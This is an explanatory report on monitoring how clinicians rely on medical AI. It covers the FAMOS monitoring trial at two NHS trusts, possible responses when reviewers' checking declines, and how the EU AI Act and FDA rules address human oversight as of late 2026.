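FAMOS, the monitoring service that Luis and colleagues tried at two NHS trusts, combines several of these methods. It tracks the images that go into an AI, the findings that come out, and how often readers accept them. None of this requires knowing the right answers. Each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results.

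The input check, reported for one trust, flagged 78 of 898 chest X-rays as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or image artefacts. At the same trust, risk-adjusted charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report each finding. They gave signals for three findings from one AI product and one from the other. The vendors did not update either product during the study, and the charts adjusted only for age and sex, so the signals came from chance or from other differences between patients. Luis and colleagues set the chance of a false alarm at about 5% for each chart, but did not correct for running many charts.

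To monitor the readers, the researchers used a mixed-effects model and a cumulative-sum chart for each reader. The model found rising agreement at one trust, but no reader's chart crossed its limits at either trust. At the trust with rising agreement, the charts compared every reader with the group's average acceptance rate of 70%. A reader who steadily accepted 80% would finish 18 acceptances above that baseline after 180 X-rays and would wrongly appear to be drifting towards automation bias, so each reader needs a personal baseline.

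Working conditions may partly explain why the trusts differed. The readers at the trust where agreement rose were radiologists in training who fitted the reviews around routine duties and on-call work. Experienced radiographers at the other trust reviewed the X-rays in dedicated sessions. This fits the older finding that people become complacent when they have other tasks to do, but the two groups also differed in profession and experience.

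The FAMOS feasibility study showed that the software can run inside two hospital systems and display results about 20 seconds after an image arrives. It was a simulation with old X-rays, so the readers' decisions affected no patients. The researchers did not introduce a known fault to see whether the service would find it, so the study gives no detection rate. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

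The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late, so the results on images and AI findings cover only one trust. A hospital that waits a year for outcomes has to keep its records for more than a year.

### Responding to an alarm

Luis and colleagues did not evaluate how a hospital should respond to an alarm. The evaluator should first look for the cause by rerunning the fixed case set to see whether the AI has changed and by testing reviewers without the AI. If errors could be severe, a second person can review the riskiest cases in the meantime.

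| Response | When it fits | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | People don't know how the AI fails | Tested, with poor results for general training |
| Rotating duties | Checking gets worse during a shift | Indirect |
| Practice without the AI | Unassisted scores have fallen | Indirect |
| Redesign | People look carefully but don't recognise errors | Tested in many short experiments, with mixed results |
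| Rollback to an earlier version | An update introduced new errors | Indirect |
| Withdrawal | The team does worse than people alone | Observed in one before-and-after study |

Retraining is the easiest response to arrange, but general training has a weak record in both the 2010 review of automation research and the tutorial experiment in *Knowing About Knowing*. Epping and colleagues' field experiment with blood cells suggests that showing reviewers the specific errors they missed is more promising, but this may also lead to more false alarms.

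The case for rotating duties is based on evidence that checking can decline within a session, but the flight-simulator experiments didn't test whether changing tasks would have helped. Rotation could also backfire if each person returns to the AI less familiar with its errors.

Practice without the AI is a reasonable response to skill loss. The closest evidence is the Norwegian colonoscopy study, but the doctors in that study stopped using the AI completely, so it doesn't show how much occasional practice would help. Practice is unlikely to help people who can still recognise errors but have stopped looking for them.

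Redesign is the response that experiments have tested most. For example, asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's output has improved reliance, but annotations did not protect nurses from misleading predictions. Most of this evidence comes from short studies, so a hospital that redesigns its display should keep updating the control chart to see whether any improvement lasts.

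Rolling back to an earlier version makes sense only if the AI has changed for the worse. Like an incompatible update, a rollback can introduce errors where users have learned to trust the AI, so the sooner it happens, the better.

Withdrawing an AI removes its benefits as well as its errors. When the Norwegian clinics stopped using their AI, inexperienced doctors' detection rate fell by about 3 percentage points, while experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Before withdrawing an AI, a hospital should check how well its staff perform without it, because their results from before the AI was introduced may no longer reflect their current ability.

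Any of these responses can look more effective than it is. Suppose the catch rate is still 60% and the alarm came from an unlucky run of misses. Reviewers will still catch about 60% of the next errors, so the response will seem to have worked. To test whether it did, the hospital can try the response on a randomly chosen half of the reviewers first and compare the two halves. The total on the chart should restart at zero afterwards.

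### What the rules require in late 2026

Three articles of the EU's AI Act bear directly on this, including Article 14, which covers human oversight. According to the European Commission, a high-risk system must allow the people who oversee it to stay aware of automation bias, monitor the system for anomalies, override its outputs and stop it. A company could argue that a written warning, an override button and a stop button are enough, even if reviewers approve everything. A regulator could reply that the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and that a catch rate of 10% is not effective.

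The law sets no numerical threshold for when to act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing can't easily address human oversight requirements. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, adds that the Act focuses on companies that provide AI systems and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. The hospital or employer controls much of that context, such as workload and shift length.

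According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk AI system must perform consistently in accuracy and robustness throughout its lifecycle, and its instructions must state its accuracy. These requirements apply to the AI, so a provider could meet them by repeatedly testing the AI alone.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 14 on human oversight. This is the best legal basis for demanding evidence about reviewers over time, but the text mentions the performance of AI systems and does not explicitly require anyone to measure reviewers. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring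 plans by 2 September 2027, and could clarify this there.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 15 of the Act, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Article 72, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect yet.

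Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A gradual decline in users' checking is not a design change, so a recruitment tool put on the market in early 2027 could stay exempt even if its users had stopped reading the CVs.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) invited comments on how to measure such devices in real use, including what should trigger a closer evaluation and how to respond when performance declines. It also asked how "clinical usage patterns and user interactions" influence performance over time. That question is closer to the subject of repeated use than anything in the three EU articles, but the FDA said the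 document was not guidance.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA paper's ideas for monitoring devices after they reach the market, which include repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of sampled cases, and checks for declining performance. The approach to approval borrows supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation from medical training, but treats the AI as the trainee. Reviewing sampled outputs shows how often the AI is wrong, but reviewers must also see users' final decisions to tell whether users catch the errors.

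The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards is stronger. Clinicians would then have to catch more of the problems that testing missed, so measuring their catch rate would become more important. Lenz doubts that the FDA will readily accept this trade-off, since it has been reluctant to do so for other devices. The FDA describes this paper, too, as neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

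The FDA has still not finalized its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle. In October 2026, the agency listed finishing it among its priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

| Measure | Evidence about the AI | Evidence about people over time | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
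| EU Article 14 | Design must allow oversight | Not explicitly required | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Article 15 | Required throughout the lifecycle | Not required | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Article 72 | Required throughout the lifetime | Arguable | Not postponed, but little effect yet |
| FDA request of 2025 | Asked about | Asked about | Comments closed, not binding |
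| FDA discussion paper of 2026 | Suggested | Possible through review of sampled cases | Comments closed, not binding |

Hospitals often have little earlier evidence to compare their monitoring results with. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. A hospital that buys one of the other devices will probably have to collect its own baseline.
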